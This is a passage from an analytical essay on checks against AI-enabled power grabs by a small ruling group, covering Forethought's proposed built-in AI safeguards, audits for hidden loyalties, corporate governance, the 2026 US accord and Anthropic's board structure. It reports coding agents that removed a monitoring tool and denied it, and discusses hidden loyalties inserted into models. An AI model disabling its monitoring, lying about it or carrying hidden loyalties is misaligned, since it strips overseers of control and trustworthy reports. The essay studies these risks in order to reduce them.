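AI could lower or raise the amount the winner must offer the loser to keep him from fighting. If the winner's AI systems cut the loser's chance of success to 4 percent, fighting is worth only 2 to him, and the winner can offer very little or nothing. But AI might also make power far more valuable. If the prize were worth 500, even a 4 percent chance would be worth 20, and the winner would have to offer more than before.

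Nothing inside the country would stop the winner from taking the payment back, as the fate of Kazakhstan's former president showed. Property abroad would be safer, as would a data centre in a country that refused to hand it over. A foreign government might honour such an arrangement for its own reasons, but it could also use the loser against the winner.

Compensation therefore works best alongside divided force, because a loser who still has some power can make sure he gets paid. Most of these devices also work best with divided force. With a lottery, a vote or a term limit, members can tell when the chair has broken an agreement, but they still need some way to make him obey it.

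### Safeguards built into the AI

In its paper on AI-enabled coups, Forethought proposes that AI systems themselves should refuse some requests that would help someone seize power. Developers already write model specs, documents that describe how a system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Forethought wants these specs to require AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or insert a hidden loyalty into an AI system. Systems could also alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, much as Venetian officials had a legal duty to report wrongdoing.

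This would restore something like the six councillors who could withhold their consent from the doge. But Forethought designed its safeguards mainly for democracies, where the law comes from outside the AI project. The nine would write their own laws. An AI system that obeyed the law would restrain the chair only if he could not change the law alone, so the built-in rule would need to be paired with a requirement that a supermajority approve any change to the law.

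He could also look for a copy of the system that lacks the rule. Forethought recommends that developers either avoid making such copies or require several people's permission to use them.

Audits for hidden loyalties would resemble the Venetian reviews, and their success would depend heavily on how much the auditors could see. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment in which teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Ideally, auditors would also see the training code, its change history, and logs of the developers' work. An ordinary company would be reluctant to show all this to outsiders, especially if its chair had something to hide.

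Developers could also make loyalties harder to insert by dividing the work among teams. One team would write the model spec, another would turn it into training data, and a third would train the system. A plotter would then need accomplices in several teams, as with Venice's overlapping boards. This protection would weaken if AI replaced the teams' members, so Forethought wants a separate group of people to stay in charge of each stage even after AI can do all the work.

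The last proposals concern access to AI. Forethought recommends that developers share AI's strategic abilities widely, so that no leader has much better advice than everyone else. It would give employees and auditors access to AI that can do AI research, so that they could detect what a leader's systems had done. It would limit access to military abilities and have several government bodies oversee them. Sharing access among the nine would be close to dividing military force among them.

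All the technical safeguards depend on systems that do not yet behave reliably. In October 2026, OpenAI reported tampering by two coding agents, one of which removed a monitoring tool and then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Lindsey of Anthropic explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems as more of their thinking goes unstated, so better tools for inspecting their internal activity are more urgently needed.

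Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that they could still help. Some would need another party's consent to remove, such as the terms of a contract between a developer and a government. Others would be harder to remove openly if people understood what they were for. Safeguards could also deter a leader who never planned a coup but might attempt one if it became easy.

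The point about temptation is the most convincing for a narrow oligarchy, because it does not require an independent court. It may also apply to Xi Jinping, whose colleagues gave him his first extra powers. The point about contracts is weaker, because a leader who controls both the developer and the government can rewrite the contract between them.

### Can a company board restrain its leaders?

The first small group to control very powerful AI might be a company's leaders. Companies have boards that can dismiss the chief executive, shareholders who vote, and auditors who check the accounts. But according to Forethought, corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for governing political power. A chief executive with superhuman AI might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are a small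 fraction of society.

Forethought takes this as a reason for governments, preferably several democracies together, to lead the first project to build AI with general human-level abilities. They would run it under a temporary agreement that they must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly, and claims only that these features are more desirable because the project might become a world government.

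One reply is that governments are not safe by default either. Bullock and colleagues warn that advanced AI could push states towards despotism by improving surveillance and control, though they also worry that governments could become too weak relative to private groups with powerful AI. Forethought argues in its paper on coups that a single centralised project would be especially dangerous, because nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the army and the government would depend on the same supplier.

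Companies also have an outside enforcer, which a ruling group lacks. If a chief executive ignores a valid vote to dismiss him, the board can go to court, and the state can enforce the judgment. Corporate governance may therefore work reasonably well as long as the state is clearly stronger than the company. It offers little protection if AI makes the company stronger than the state, or if the head of government and the head of the company work together.

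The case for a government project is strongest if several governments share it, because each could object to a power grab by another. Their ability to stop one depends on whether each keeps its own access to the systems and the computing power. If the project were based in one country whose government could cut off the others, they could still object but would have no means of enforcing their objections.

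### Safeguards in December 2026

The main American arrangement is an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It leaves open whether to make these steps law later.

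On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

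These commitments do little to bind the companies' leaders. Each company hires its own auditor, and the accord has no penalty for ignoring the findings. The controls are also aimed at a different danger, that of AI doing what its developer did not intend. They are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", so a model that carried out a chief executive's secret plans as instructed might pass.

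The accord could still be a starting point. Safety teams and auditors keep records and know how to interpret them, and a future law could give them access to training data and require them to report to someone other than the chief executive. In the power-grab example, the accord may slightly raise the chance of detecting a grab, but it does not raise the chance of stopping one.

Anthropic's plans for its stock market listing offer a rare detailed example of a small group with formal checks. Its seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, while an independent trust will elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that the founders act together through a company that owns a single special share, and that ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them. The board also has a committee on safety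 and risk.

Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile investor who won one election could then replace only about a third of the board. But staggered terms would delay an attempt to replace bad directors just as much.

The trust is the main formal check on Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, before the listing, the trustees served one-year terms and chose their own successors, and the agreement governing the trust was not public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

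If that reading is right, the employees are an important check on the founders, who would need their votes. This check could survive automation better than a threat to resign, because an engineer whose work AI can do loses most of his influence as a worker but keeps his votes as long as he keeps his shares.

Anthropic has no equivalent of the Venetian limit on relatives. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president, both sat on the board in October, and KSL reports that she will join the nominating and governance committee. Stock exchange rules do not require that committee to be independent, because the trust controls a majority of the board. The siblings' two votes matter little while outsiders control the board, but they would matter more if the outsiders lost their majority.

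All these arrangements depend on American company law and on courts that can enforce it. They show what founders may accept under a state's authority, but not what the same people would accept if nobody could compel them.

### Would sharing power help people outside the group?

The main objection to all these devices is that they could protect an oligarchy from everyone else as well as from its own leader. The Serrata made Venice's nobles more secure partly by excluding other families, and the rulers' powerful relatives in Bahrain and Kuwait blocked concessions to the public. If the nine stopped fighting one another, outsiders would lose one of their best chances to gain rights.

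Supermajority rules make a ruling group even less likely to share power with outsiders. Suppose each member has an independent 30 percent chance of wanting to give outsiders a real share in government. A single ruler would then do so 30 percent of the time, a group that needed five votes out of nine about 10 percent of the time, and one that needed seven only 0.4 percent of the time.

Defenders of shared power can reply that a ruling group is easier to open up than a single ruler, because its members sometimes need outside help. In Aristotle's account, oligarchs who were losing a quarrel called on the people. In Kuwait in 1938, a discontented member of the ruling family presided over the merchants' elected council. If one member who wanted reform could bring it about alone, the chance of reform in the example would be 96 percent. That figure is far too optimistic, since the emir closed the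 Kuwaiti council after about six months, but it shows how much the chance of reform depends on whether it takes one member or seven.

Advanced AI would weaken this reply. Oligarchs used to call on the people because the people could fight, strike or refuse to pay taxes. A member of the nine who has his own AI-run force may not need the people, and they may not be able to save a member who has none. Outsiders would be worth recruiting only if they still controlled something that mattered, such as their own AI systems, an independent electricity supply or a real vote.

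The number of rulers alone is also a poor argument for preferring a group of nine to a single ruler. Forethought measures the gain in moral diversity by how many orders of magnitude more people have a say. Going from one ruler to nine adds less than one order of magnitude, compared with eight for going from one ruler to a hundred million voters.

The nine could make it easier to widen their group than to narrow it. They might require seven votes to expel a member or cancel an election, but only three to create a new seat. Outsiders would have to elect the new member, because otherwise the chair could fill new seats with his followers. The new member would also need access to the AI systems, since a representative who could not see or stop anything would offer little protection.

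The members would have a selfish reason to accept such a rule early, while none knew who would win the next struggle. Any of the nine might lose his place and have to live under whatever the other eight decided. If outsiders had courts, property rights and some share of AI by then, he would have them too. A chair who was sure of winning would not have this reason to accept the rule.
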